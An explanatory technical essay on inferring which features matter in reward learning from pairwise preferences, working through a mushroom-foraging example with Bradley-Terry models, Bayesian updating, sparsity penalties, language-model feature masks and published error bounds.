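# Inferring which features matter for reward when users do not name them

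## What has to be inferred, and from what answers

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program infers a reward function from a person's answers. The function scores outcomes roughly as that person would, and a robot can then look for actions that score well. The older practice is to write the function by hand, which works badly whenever good behaviour is hard to put into a formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the household robot and the car in busy traffic as examples. It reviews the alternative, in which people judge samples of behaviour and the program fits a reward function to their judgements.

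Users are usually shown two examples and asked which they prefer. People find this easier than giving scores, but each answer contains little information. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) puts it at one bit, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. The answer also doesn't include the reason for the choice. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot driving off-road. Someone may prefer one route because it keeps clear of obstacles, is smoother, or avoids bad ground, and the recorded choice is the same in every case.

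The program has to find out which properties of the examples the person cares about and how much each one matters.

### A forager and six features

Mushroom foraging is a convenient toy case. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) introduced it as a task in which learning by trial and error can be deadly. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gave each mushroom six features: texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. (From here on, the mushroom's weight is called "heaviness", because "weight" will have another meaning.) Each feature has three possible values (smell can be stinky, neutral or pleasant), so there are 3⁶ = 729 distinct mushrooms.

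These six are the candidate features, which include everything the learner can measure, whether or not anybody cares about it. A feature is relevant if changing its value changes the user's true reward. Which features of a mushroom are relevant therefore depends on the user. Peng and colleagues point out that a chef wants flavour, while a collector wants something exotic to look at.

Take a forager who cares about colour and smell and nothing else. She likes green best and dislikes a stink, and colour counts twice as much with her as smell. Give every feature value a score of −1, 0 or +1, and show her these two mushrooms:

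| Feature | Mushroom A | Mushroom B | A minus B | Her reward weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture | rough (−1) | smooth (+1) | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | green (+1) | yellow (0) | +1 | 2 | +2 |
| Shape | round (0) | round (0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Height | tall (+1) | medium (0) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Heaviness | light (−1) | light (−1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smell | stinky (−1) | neutral (0) | −1 | 1 | −1 |

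Her reward function is linear, which means that she multiplies each feature's score by a reward weight and adds up the results:

R(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

Mushroom A gets 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, and mushroom B gets 0. A is better by one unit because the green outweighs the stink.

Peng and colleagues use a slightly more general form, which first gives each feature value a score and then applies the reward weights to those scores. This helps with colour, whose values have no natural order. In their mushroom task, the reward weights are whole numbers from −2 to 2, and a weight of zero means that the feature is irrelevant.

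A linear reward adds up the contributions of separate features, which is a strong assumption. It cannot represent a forager who likes green only on a smooth mushroom, unless someone adds "green and smooth" as a feature. Peng and colleagues mention a worse case, the person who prefers a football to a basketball and has no opinion about bounciness, colour or size. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* rejects linear rewards as too inexpressive for robots and fits a flexible curve instead. The linear form does give "relevant" an exact meaning, since a feature is relevant when its weight is not zero.

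### From rewards to choices

People slip, hesitate and change their minds, so the learner needs a model of how a reward turns into a choice. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The gap between the two mushrooms is 1, so the forager picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. If B stank as well, the smells would cancel, which would widen the gap to 2 and raise the probability to 0.88. With a gap of zero, the forager is equally likely to pick either mushroom.

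The formula contains only the difference between the two rewards, so any feature that has the same value for both mushrooms cancels out, whatever its weight.

Choices alone also can't determine the overall scale of the weights. In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) multiply the reward by a "rationality coefficient", which is high for people who rarely choose against their own reward. A forager with weights of 2 and 1 and a coefficient of 1 behaves exactly like one with weights of 4 and 2 and a coefficient of one half. A learner therefore has to fix either the coefficient or the scale of the weights by convention.

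The learner observes that the forager chose A and works backwards, looking for reward weights that make her choices probable. In practice, it minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the sum of −log P over the choices she made. One choice isn't enough to identify the weights, because a different forager, who cares only about height and gives it a weight of 1, also picks A with a probability of 0.73.

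With five possible values for each of six weights, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 reward functions. If the forager never makes a mistake, her choice of A eliminates the 7,050 that rank B higher. It leaves 7,050 that rank A higher and 1,525 that rank the two mushrooms equally. Of the functions that rank A higher, 1,400 give zero weight to colour, the feature that decided her choice.

### Two unknowns in one number

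A reward weight answers two questions at once, and it helps to pull them apart. Write each weight as a product:

wⱼ = zⱼ × sⱼ

Here zⱼ is an inclusion indicator, 1 if feature j is relevant and 0 if not, and sⱼ is a size, which may be positive or negative but not zero. The forager's indicators, in the order of the table, are 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1. Her sizes are 2 for colour and 1 for smell, and the other four sizes have no effect. Six indicators allow 2⁶ = 64 patterns of relevance.

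With a limited number of answers, hardly any of the estimated weights in w will be zero, so estimating w alone does not show which features are irrelevant. *Statistical inference of travelers' route choice preferences with system-level data* (2022), which applies the same kind of model to road traffic, notes that the weight of an irrelevant feature should converge to zero as data accumulate. Until then, including that feature can make the estimates for the relevant features less precise. An explicit indicator lets the learner start from the belief that the reward function is sparse, meaning that most of the z's are 0. It also lets the learner use an answer like "I only looked at the colour", which is evidence about z but gives almost no information about s.

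Economists who study choices have used much the same construction for years. They run discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people choose between options described by a few attributes (their word for features). Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025), in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, start from the 32 possible patterns of attention over five attributes of health. An attribute has zero weight in patterns where it is ignored and the same weight in all the others. Arora, Quaife and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete choice analysis of health worker job preferences in Ethiopia*, have six attributes and so 64 patterns, as with the mushrooms. Estimating a separate probability for each pattern would take 63 extra parameters. They use only six by giving each attribute its own probability of receiving attention, which assumes that ignoring one attribute makes a person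 neither more nor less likely to ignore another.

The indicator in a reward function is supposed to record whether a feature matters to the respondent, but the economists' indicator records whether she attended to it, which can differ.

### What a person can answer

Even when people simply choose between two examples, systems differ in the answers they allow. Kaufmann and colleagues report that many systems let people call the two equally good, and the learner then usually treats each as having had an even chance of being chosen. Some also accept "I can't compare these" and drop the pair.

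A feature judgement is anything the user says about a single feature. One kind names the feature that decided a choice, which Basu and colleagues collect by asking, with each choice, which feature was most responsible for it. Our forager would say colour. That is good evidence that colour's indicator is 1, and that colour mattered more than smell in this pair. It doesn't show whether the forager likes or dislikes a given colour, because people who love green and people who loathe it would both answer "colour", and only the choice reveals which they are. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore class such answers as supplementary, because they cannot yield a reward function by themselves. Basu and colleagues also let users answer "I don't know", in which case the learner uses only the choice.

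Nayak and colleagues have people tick all the reasons that apply from a fixed list, such as "safe clearance" and "smoothness". These are words people use about routes, and they need not correspond one-to-one to the quantities the robot measures.

In a feature comparison, the user says which example is better on one named feature. Peng and colleagues ask whether the user prefers the size of mushroom A or mushroom B, then repeat the question for colour and other features. Each answer gives the direction of the user's preference on that feature, but does not fully establish whether the feature matters to them. A forager who has never let height affect a decision may still name the taller mushroom when asked. In the formal set-up of Peng and colleagues, a user can be indifferent between two whole mushrooms but not between two heights, so a user who doesn't care about height cannot say so. *Learning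 Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) uses a related question, in which of two situations a given feature is better respected, but accepts "equivalent" as an answer.

Users can also answer in free text. "I took the green one even though it stinks" names both relevant features and gives a direction for each. How much of that information is kept depends on how the text is translated. Peng and colleagues have a language model turn each description into a string of ones and zeros, one digit per feature, which gives the z's but omits the signs. Sumers and colleagues model a description as a feature together with a value, such as "blue, −2". Such a message gives both indicator and size, and it can concern a mushroom that isn't there, which a choice between two visible mushrooms cannot do.

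The user may also choose without commenting on features at all. This must be the most common case, if only because most systems never ask about features. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that feature-level answers may be easier to learn from, but that people can find abstract judgements harder than an intuitive choice between whole examples, which is a reason not to ask.

### Three ways to arrive at zero

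Suppose that after thirty choices the learner's estimate for some feature is about zero. The feature may be irrelevant, as heaviness is for our forager, but an estimate near zero can also have other causes.

She may not have attended to smell. Say that it comes last in the printed description of each mushroom, and by the tenth pair she has stopped reading that far. From then on she chooses as if she didn't care about smell, even though she would mind a stinky mushroom in her kitchen. Choice modellers call this attribute non-attendance, though Jiang and colleagues use the term both for people who ignore an attribute because it doesn't matter to them and for people who ignore it to simplify a tiring task. Arora and colleagues add that a model can misclassify a low weight as non-attendance. The same difficulty arises when robots learn from demonstrations. According to *Robots That Know What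 to Ask* (2026), a robot can justifiably assume that a person attended to a feature only if the robot had directed her attention to it.

Another possibility is that the feature never varied. If every mushroom in the patch is round, shape contributes w × 0 to every comparison, and all values of w fit the choices equally well. The weight is not identifiable, however many choices are collected from that patch. Holding a feature fixed within a single pair is harmless and often deliberate. Jiang and colleagues study surveys that use attribute overlap, holding two of the five attributes equal in each question to make it easier. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) restricts its pairs to differ in at most two features, so with six features at least four would be equal in every pair. It becomes a problem when a feature stays fixed across the whole data set, because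 a learner that favours small weights will then give shape a weight of zero that can't be distinguished from its other zeros.

Lack of variation is easy to detect from the examples, without asking the user anything. Irrelevance and inattention are much harder to tell apart because both produce the same choices.

Unmentioned features have a similar ambiguity. A forager asked why she took mushroom A may just say "it's green". She leaves out texture because she doesn't care about it. She also leaves out shape, but both mushrooms are round, so she could hardly have cited it even if she did care. Smell matters to her, and she noticed it, but she leaves it out because it counted against the mushroom she chose.

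### Four positions

Researchers disagree about how to fill in the indicators and have taken four approaches. The traditional approach is to fix the features beforehand and use the choices only to find the weights. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* attributes this approach to most earlier work on programs that select their own questions. A second approach is to give the learner a long list of candidate features and infer from the choices alone which are relevant. Basu and colleagues instead ask the user which feature decided each choice, and use the answer as evidence along with the choice. Peng and colleagues also treat the features that a user leaves out of her explanation as irrelevant, at least to the choice she was explaining.

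## The case for fixing the features before learning

If someone decides in advance which features matter, the choices only have to determine the weights. Suppose the forager's list contains only colour and smell. If each weight can take five values, there are 5² = 25 possible reward functions, compared with 15,625 for six features. A choice carries at most one bit, so identifying the right function takes at least five choices with two features and at least fourteen with six. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, tries to get more information from each choice by asking better questions, whereas shortening the list reduces the information needed.

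According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), choices can also identify only the directions of the weight vector that change the difference in reward. If a feature list includes mass in both grams and ounces, each gets its own weight, but the choices can determine only their combined effect. Anyone writing the list by hand would remove one of the two before learning begins.

### Updating beliefs about the weights

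The usual method is Bayesian. The learner starts with a probability for every possible set of weights (the prior) and multiplies it by the probability of each answer under those weights. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, write this out for a robot arm that people can teach in three ways. They can guide the arm through the whole task (demonstrations, D), push it while it moves (corrections, C) or rank its motions (preferences, Q):

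P(w | D, C, Q) ∝ P(D | w) × P(C | w) × P(Q | w) × P(w)

The terms multiply because, once the weights are given, each type of answer is assumed to be independent of the others. With pairwise choices alone, and the same assumption about separate choices, the update has one Bradley-Terry factor per choice:

P(w | choices) ∝ P(w) × P(choice 1 | w) × P(choice 2 | w) × …

Each of the 25 reward functions starts with a prior probability of 0.04. The forager picks mushroom A, which is greener and smells worse than B. Under her true weights, 2 for colour and 1 for smell, that choice had a probability of 0.73. The average probability of the choice over all 25 functions is 0.5, so the probability of the true weights rises to 0.04 × 0.73 / 0.5 ≈ 0.058. The most probable function is now the one with weights of 2 for colour and −2 for smell, at 0.079, which describes somebody who strongly prefers both green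 mushrooms and bad smells.

Next, she chooses a pleasant-smelling mushroom over a stinky one that is otherwise identical. The probability of the stink-lover hypothesis falls to 0.004, and the true weights become the most probable, at 0.156.

This calculation is exact because a computer can go through all 25 cases. When weights can take any value, the computer has to work with samples. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, use Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible weights that visits each region roughly in proportion to its probability. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, use a particle filter. They draw many guesses at the user's weights, reweight each guess by how well it predicted the latest answer, fit a bell curve to the result and draw new guesses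 from that curve.

Known features also let a program calculate which question to ask next, which it can't do for features that aren't on its list. Handa and colleagues use ten features and describe each option by exactly two of them, which allows 45 options and 990 pairs. For each pair, their program calculates how much the user's answer should reduce its uncertainty about the feature weights, and it asks about the pair with the largest expected reduction.

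When the features are fixed in advance, learning produces a short list of weights, one for each named feature. A forager who reads "colour 2, smell −2" can immediately see that the weight on smell is wrong. Katz and colleagues say they kept hand-written features in a model that also contains a neural network because they wanted it to be interpretable.

### Who writes the list

In most of this work, a designer chooses the features before learning begins. Katz and colleagues model driving with four features: staying near the centre of a lane, keeping speed, pointing along the road, and keeping clear of the other car. They define each feature so that more is better and allow no negative weights, so the direction of a preference never has to be inferred from people's choices. This puts in a lot of knowledge by hand. Doing so seems safe for driving, since hardly anyone wants to crash, but it would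 be a bad idea for the colour of mushrooms.

The user can write the list instead. Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, asked 18 people to do this for a simulated robot arm. From 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures, the participants typed in whichever mattered for a task such as picking up something to drink water from. The language model GPT-4 did the same job by answering yes or no for each candidate. The robot then learned to copy demonstrations while seeing only the listed features. It did about as well with GPT-4's lists as with the human ones, and GPT-4's lists took users much less time.

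This work used imitation learning, which has no reward function, and its tasks were mostly about the meanings of words. For example, the right answer to "a vowel with multiple colours" doesn't depend on who is asking.

Personal preferences are harder to infer because people leave them out of the task description. In an example from *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), a user tells a robot to "throw away the can" but also wants it to keep away from electronics. The paper's program looks for two demonstrations in which the person behaved differently although the listed features were the same. It then prompts GPT-4 for preferences that would explain the difference, with a probability for each. If no explanation stands out, it asks the user.

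The method tended to beat lists based on the instruction alone, but the improvement was statistically significant on only four of nine simulated tasks. In a separate study, 12 people found describing a preference in a sentence less effort than editing a feature list. Peng, Bobu and colleagues treated these participants' edited lists as the correct answers, so the study can't show whether people edit such lists correctly.

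Handa and colleagues come closest to the forager's situation, with pairwise choices and Bradley-Terry weights. GPT-4 reads a description of the domain, here news articles, and writes ten features such as whether an article discusses science. It also ranks them by importance, and the ranking sets the prior: every weight starts with an average of zero, and the spread around zero shrinks in proportion to 1.2 − 0.12i for the feature in place i. (If the count starts at 1, the tenth feature has no spread at all and no answer can ever move its weight. If it starts at 0, the last feature has a tenth of the first one's spread.)

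About 40 people in each condition answered questions for five minutes and then chose between articles in 15 pairs. Given the same questions and answers, the explicit weights predicted these choices better than GPT-4 did from reading the conversation, which is decent evidence for tracking weights. But predictions were far better in another condition, where GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, than in any of the pairwise conditions. People can mention things outside the ten features when they answer open-ended questions, which may explain the difference, though the experiment doesn't establish this.

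### Relevance masks from a language model

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) tests what happens when a language model gets the relevant features wrong. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from demonstrations. In the paper, a robot arm carries a coffee mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. Given an instruction such as "stay away from the laptop", GPT-4o returns a mask, a string of 19 ones and zeros marking which numbers matter.

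There are two ways to use the mask. A hard mask sets every number marked 0 to zero before the reward model sees it. A soft mask leaves the numbers in place and adds a penalty to the training loss. The program adds random noise to one masked number at a time and penalises the model by the amount its reward changes:

total loss = loss on the demonstrations + λ × (change in reward when masked numbers change)

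Hwang and colleagues use a neural network, but the penalty is easier to understand with a linear reward. Adding noise ε to feature j changes the reward by wⱼε, so the penalty is proportional to the sum of |wⱼ| over the masked features. It pushes those weights towards zero, but enough evidence can overcome it. A hard mask is the same as giving those features a prior probability of zero of being relevant, which no evidence can raise.

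In simulation, the robot's preferences covered five features, such as the distance to the laptop, each of which it should increase, decrease or ignore. Excluding the preference that ignores every feature, this gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. Soft masks matched or beat a model that received the instruction without any mask, and needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations. Hard masking also beat that model when the masks were perfect. With GPT-4o's masks, hard masking did poorly, especially when there were more demonstrations.

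The quality of the masks depended on the instruction. Hwang and colleagues measured it on six simple preferences, each about a single object:

| Instruction | Share of the marked numbers that were relevant | Share of the relevant numbers that were marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ("Stay away from the laptop") | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Ambiguous ("Stay away") | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by GPT-5 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

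For the last row, GPT-5 compared the demonstration with the shortest path and filled in the missing words. This removed many irrelevant numbers from the masks but may also have removed a few relevant ones. The perfect score for clear instructions is hard to reconcile with the failure of hard masks unless GPT-4o dropped relevant numbers when a preference involved several features, as Hwang and colleagues suspect.

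Another experiment used a real robot arm, with 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences by two experts. It measured regret, the true reward lost by picking a motion that isn't the best available. Soft masks from GPT-4o cut regret by 45 per cent compared with the model without masks, and perfect masks cut it by 59 per cent, so errors in the masks increased regret even when the learner could overrule them. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model may make fewer errors. However, the clear instructions named the feature that mattered. A forager who only says "I prefer this one" gives the language model much less information about which features matter.

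### When the list is too short

Suppose the designer lists colour and forgets smell. The forager chooses between pairs in which one mushroom is a step greener, and its smell is two steps better half the time and two steps worse the other half. The true gap in reward is 4 or 0, so she picks the greener mushroom with probability 0.98 or 0.50, which averages 0.74. A learner that models only colour will fit a weight of about 1.05, roughly half the true value, and treat the effect of smell as noise. It also can't tell a fragrant green mushroom from a stinking one, and its output doesn't show that a feature is missing.

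Katz and colleagues proposed a repair in 2021, which makes it early work. They keep the four driving features and add a fifth, the output of a small neural network that they train on the same choices:

R = (weights × hand-written features) + (weight × network feature)

The network receives the car's position across the road, its heading, its speed and its distance from the other car. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more likely, and periodically also updates all five weights.

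Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 questions about which of two simulated manoeuvres they preferred. Seventy of each driver's answers trained the network, and the other 30 were used to pick the best five of 40 training runs. On another 75 pairs, the same for everybody, adding a fifth feature to the four improved prediction accuracy by 2% to 21% for every driver except the one whose choices the four already predicted best. The four features alone produced almost identical ideal routes for nearly everyone, while adding the fifth showed some differences between drivers.

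It is less clear what the network had learned. For one driver, its output peaked when the car pointed straight down the road and dropped near the other car, but heading and distance to the other car were both on the original list. The network may have corrected the shape of the existing features as much as it supplied a missing one. Its output also has no name, and Katz and colleagues had to plot slices of it to guess at its meaning, so adding the network loses some of the readability that made a fixed list attractive. The program also chose its 100 questions using the four original features alone. Every manoeuvre it showed was one that some weighting of those four would favour, so the questions were poorly suited to finding a fifth feature.

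*Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that produces named features. The method fits reward weights to the current list of features, computes the best motion under those weights, and shows it to GPT-4o next to the person's demonstration. GPT-4o names one feature that would explain the difference and writes code to measure it. The method then adds the feature to the list, fits the weights again and repeats.

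In a task where a simulated arm had to keep a cup away from a laptop, this method earned 0.90 of the best possible reward when the destination changed, compared with 0.53 for a list that GPT-4o wrote in one go from the task description. Such lists tended to include many irrelevant features. In one test, where the person the arm had to avoid stood somewhere new, the method scored only slightly higher than the GPT-4o list (0.53 against 0.50). The program also decided when to stop by checking its motions against the true features, which a real learner doesn't have.

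Mehta and Losey go further and drop the fixed list of features. They argue that robots will inevitably face tasks that need features nobody programmed, so they train a neural network to compute the reward directly, with any available features as extra inputs.

### Two assumptions in one phrase

Mehta and Losey describe the older approach as giving the robot features that are "potentially relevant" and leaving it to determine which are important. A few lines later, they write that the robot has access to "the task-relevant features". The first description assumes that the list includes everything the user cares about, while the second also assumes that somebody has removed everything she doesn't care about.

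Their equation needs only a complete list of candidates, because an irrelevant feature can end up with a weight near zero. The other methods differ:

| Method | Are the candidate features known? | Is the relevant subset known? |
|---|---|---|
| Mehta and Losey, equation for known features | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Katz and colleagues | Only four of them; a network stands in for the rest | No |
| Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues | Yes, from the simulator | Yes, GPT-4 or a person selects it |
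| Peng, Bobu and colleagues | Yes, from the simulator | Yes, after GPT-4 or the user names the hidden preference |
| Handa and colleagues | Yes, GPT-4 writes all ten | No, the ranking only sets the prior |
| Hwang and colleagues, hard mask | Yes, 19 numbers | Yes |
| Hwang and colleagues, soft mask | Yes, 19 numbers | Provisionally; demonstrations can overrule the mask |
| Peng, Li and colleagues | No, GPT-4o adds to the list | No, though each addition is a guess at a relevant feature |

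The drop from 15,625 reward functions to 25 depends on knowing which features are relevant, and that is the harder part. A designer who writes one list for both the chef and the collector has to include every feature that either might care about. Each of them will then give some features zero weight, and unless somebody asks them which, the learner has to infer it from their choices.

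## The case for learning relevance from choices alone

Supporters of learning relevance from choices alone don't see a problem if a user ignores most of the listed features. If only a few features have nonzero weights, a program can search for the few that explain the user's choices without asking the user about features.

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) gives the example of a phone buyer who decides on price, camera and interface and hardly cares where the phone was made. The paper adds that some feature lists have thousands or millions of entries, too many for anyone to sort beforehand. With language models, the features are often the numbers in the network's last hidden layer. These have no names, so a user couldn't say which of them determined her choice.

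### Twenty choices and two features

Suppose the forager's list has only two features, colour and height, and she cares only about colour, with a weight of 2. She answers 20 questions. One mushroom is always a step greener than the other. In ten questions the greener one is also a step taller, and in the other ten it is a step shorter. She picks the greener mushroom 9 times in the first ten and 8 times in the second. (Her true weight predicts about 8.8 each time.)

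Fitting both weights freely gives 1.79 for colour and 0.41 for height. The height weight is due to chance, because she picked the taller mushroom 11 times out of 20. Fitting a hundred irrelevant features would produce a hundred such weights. There are three common ways to get rid of them.

The most direct way to limit the number of features is to allow at most k non-zero weights. The program tries every subset of k features, fits the weights for each, and keeps the subset with the lowest cross-entropy loss. Statisticians call this an l0 constraint, after the "l0 norm", the number of non-zero weights.

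| Features allowed | Best weights | Loss over 20 choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 13.86 |
| Height | 0.20 | 13.76 |
| Colour | 1.73 | 8.45 |
| Both | 1.79 (colour), 0.41 (height) | 8.25 |

With k = 1, the program picks colour. With k = 2, it adds height back for an improvement of 0.2, so someone has to choose k well. The number of combinations to search also grows quickly, from 15 ways to pick 2 features out of 6 to about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 out of 100. Yao and colleagues use this estimator as a theoretical benchmark because it is generally too slow to run.

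The l1 penalty avoids the search. The program minimises

average loss per choice + β × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In linear regression this method is known as the lasso. To see why it produces exact zeros, start with a height weight of zero and raise it very slightly. The forager picked the taller mushroom in 1/20 more of the questions than an even split, so the average loss falls at a rate of 0.05 per unit of weight. If β is 0.1, the penalty rises twice as fast as the loss falls, and the best height weight is exactly zero.

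The penalty also shrinks the colour weight. She picked the greener mushroom 85 per cent of the time, but the penalised fit predicts only 75 per cent, which corresponds to a colour weight of 1.10, little more than half the true value. Refitting the selected feature without the penalty raises the weight to 1.73. The method doesn't require knowing k, and standard software runs it quickly even on long lists of features.

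### Putting a lump of probability on zero

The third method is Bayesian and uses the product wⱼ = zⱼ × sⱼ from the first section. Its "spike and slab" prior puts some probability on a weight of exactly zero (the spike) and spreads the rest over other values (the slab). For example, each feature might have a prior probability of 1/3 of being relevant, and a relevant feature might be equally likely to have a weight of −2, −1, 1 or 2.

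With two features there are four patterns of relevance. For each one, the program computes the probability of the 20 choices under every combination of sizes that the pattern allows, and takes the average. It multiplies this by the pattern's prior probability, then divides by the total over all four patterns:

P(z | choices) ∝ P(z) × average over s of P(choices | z, s)

| Relevant features | Prior | Average probability of the choices (millionths) | Prior × average | Posterior |
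|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.444 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.023 |
| Colour only | 0.222 | 72.6 | 16.1 | 0.877 |
| Height only | 0.222 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Both | 0.111 | 16.4 | 1.8 | 0.099 |

The posterior probability that a feature is included is the sum of the rows that contain it. Colour gets 0.877 + 0.099 ≈ 0.98, and height gets 0.001 + 0.099 = 0.10, down from 0.33. Height keeps some probability because weights of 2 for colour and 1 for height fit her choices nearly as well as colour alone. But most of the sixteen combinations of sizes in the "both" row predict her choices badly, which lowers the row's average. This averaging disfavours extra features even without an explicit penalty.

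These numbers depend on the prior. If each feature starts with a probability of 1/2, height ends up at 0.18.

If the list also included smell, and both mushrooms in every pair smelled the same, smell's inclusion probability would stay at 1/3. The l1 penalty would give both smell and height a weight of zero, so only the Bayesian output distinguishes a feature with evidence against it from one with no evidence either way.

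### How quickly the error falls

Yao and colleagues worked out how much sparsity helps in principle. They assume that the reward is linear in d known candidate features, at most k of which are relevant, and estimate it from n pairwise choices. Their results cover a family of choice models that includes Bradley-Terry. They measure error by squaring the difference between the estimated and true reward gaps for the two examples in each question, then averaging over the questions.

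| Setting | The error shrinks in proportion to |
|---|---|
| No sparsity, best possible method | d/n |
| Sparse reward, best possible method | k log(d/k)/n |
| Sparse reward, l1 penalty, no condition on correlations between features | at worst √(k log d / n) |
| Sparse reward, l1 penalty, with a condition on the features | at worst k log d / n |

"Best possible" refers to the worst case. For any method, there is some sparse reward function on which its error shrinks no faster than k log(d/k)/n, and the l0 constraint achieves that rate. The k reflects the number of weights to estimate, and the logarithm reflects the added error from having to find out which weights they are. Doubling the length of the list doubles d/n but adds only about 0.7k to k log(d/k). This is the best mathematical argument for the position, because a learner can start with a very long list and add only modestly to its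 error.

Halving the error bound takes four times as many choices under the slower l1 rate and twice as many under the faster one. The faster rate needs a restricted eigenvalue condition, which roughly means that any change in the weights that falls mainly on a few features must noticeably change the reward gaps in the data. A feature list with mass in both grams and ounces fails this condition.

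### Good predictions with the wrong features

The theorem bounds the error in predicted gaps, but a small error doesn't mean the estimate has found the right features. In the forager's 20 choices, the true gap is always 2. The free fit wrongly includes height and predicts gaps of 2.20 and 1.39, with an average squared error of 0.21. The l1 fit correctly leaves out height but predicts a gap of 1.10 every time, with an error of 0.81, about four times as large.

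For the l1 penalty, Yao and colleagues also bound the error in the weights themselves, again under the restricted eigenvalue condition. If every relevant weight is more than twice as large as this error bound, discarding all estimates smaller than the bound leaves exactly the relevant features. Some relevant weights could still be too small, and a user with 20 answers cannot check whether they are.

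The bounds also can't say how many answers are enough. For the l0 constraint, the upper bound is

(24ω²σ²/γ²) × (k log(d/k) + log(1/δ)) / n

where σ is the noise in the choices, δ is the permitted probability that the bound fails, and ω and γ describe the slope and curvature of the choice model. With the Bradley-Terry values that Yao and colleagues give, ω = 0.73 and γ = 0.10, and a noise level of 1, the constant in front is about 1,280. Those values assume that the weight vector has a length of at most 1 and that no two examples are more than 1 apart, in which case the squared error can't exceed 4 anyway. With two relevant features out of six, the bound only drops below 4 after more than 700 choices. The constant for the faster l1 rate is larger still, at about 6,800.

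Another problem with the faster l1 rate is that its published constant depends on the number of features, d. Yao and colleagues treat the largest distance between two examples as fixed while d grows, but their restricted eigenvalue condition implies that the squared difference on each feature averages at least ½ over the questions. With 100 features, some pair must then be at least √50 ≈ 7.1 apart. At that distance γ falls from 0.10 to about 0.0004, and the bound divides by γ². A different proof might avoid this dependence.

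The lower bound is also restricted, since it requires at least eight times as many candidate features as relevant ones. It doesn't cover the forager's six mushroom features, two of which are relevant. The theory suits lists of hundreds or thousands of features much better than a list this short.

### When the l1 penalty finds the right subset

A linear reward with Bradley-Terry choices is a logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features, so results about selecting variables in logistic regression apply. Most of them extend results for ordinary linear regression, where the main requirement, called incoherence, is that when an irrelevant feature is predicted from the relevant ones, the absolute values of the coefficients add up to less than 1. If height equals 0.6 × colour + 0.6 × smell plus some noise, they add up to 1.2. For a person who likes both colour and smell,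 the lasso will then wrongly include height, however much data there is.

*On the support recovery of marginal regression* (2019) proves that, with unlimited data, incoherence is essentially necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the right features with the right signs, whatever those signs are. With the same data, ordinary least squares would recover the exact weights as long as no feature is an exact linear combination of others. So when the lasso gets the features or signs wrong in this setting, the cause is its penalty, since the data contain enough information to find the right ones.

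For logistic models, *Honest variable selection in linear and logistic regression models* (2008) gives similar conditions. The relevant feature weights must exceed a minimum size, and a weighted version of the correlations between features must be small. The choice model determines how much weight each question gets in those correlations. A question on which the forager is undecided gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and one that she answers the same way 98 per cent of the time gets about 0.02. *Estimation And Selection Via Absolute Penalized Convex Minimization* (2011) also proves a selection theorem, with logistic regression as an example, and notes that the matrix of correlations is independent of the true feature weights only in the linear case. In reward learning, then, whether the l1 penalty selects the right features depends partly on the true feature weights, which are still to be estimated.

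Other estimators rely on weaker assumptions. *Support recovery without incoherence* (2014) studies penalties that level off for large weights, so they stop shrinking the weights of features that clearly matter. In its simulations, these penalties found the right subset once the sample was big enough, even though the features violated incoherence. For linear regression, *Variable Selection with Exponential Weights and l0-Penalization* (2012) shows that a Bayesian posterior over subsets concentrates on the right one under much weaker conditions than the lasso needs. The non-zero weights must still be large enough, because no estimator can reliably distinguish a feature that matters very slightly from one that doesn't matter.

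### Tests on synthetic and language-model data

Yao and colleagues tested the l1 penalty on artificial preferences over 100 features. They drew each feature independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, gave k randomly chosen features non-zero weights, and generated choices from the Bradley-Terry model. Over 20 repetitions, the penalised fit predicted reward gaps better than plain maximum likelihood, most clearly when there were few relevant features or few choices. In a separate search, they varied the number of choices, n, from 10 to 100,000 and found that the best penalty shrank roughly as 1/√n, as the theory predicts. These results support the theorem, but independent features are the easiest case, and the comparison scored only the reward gaps, not whether the method found the right features.

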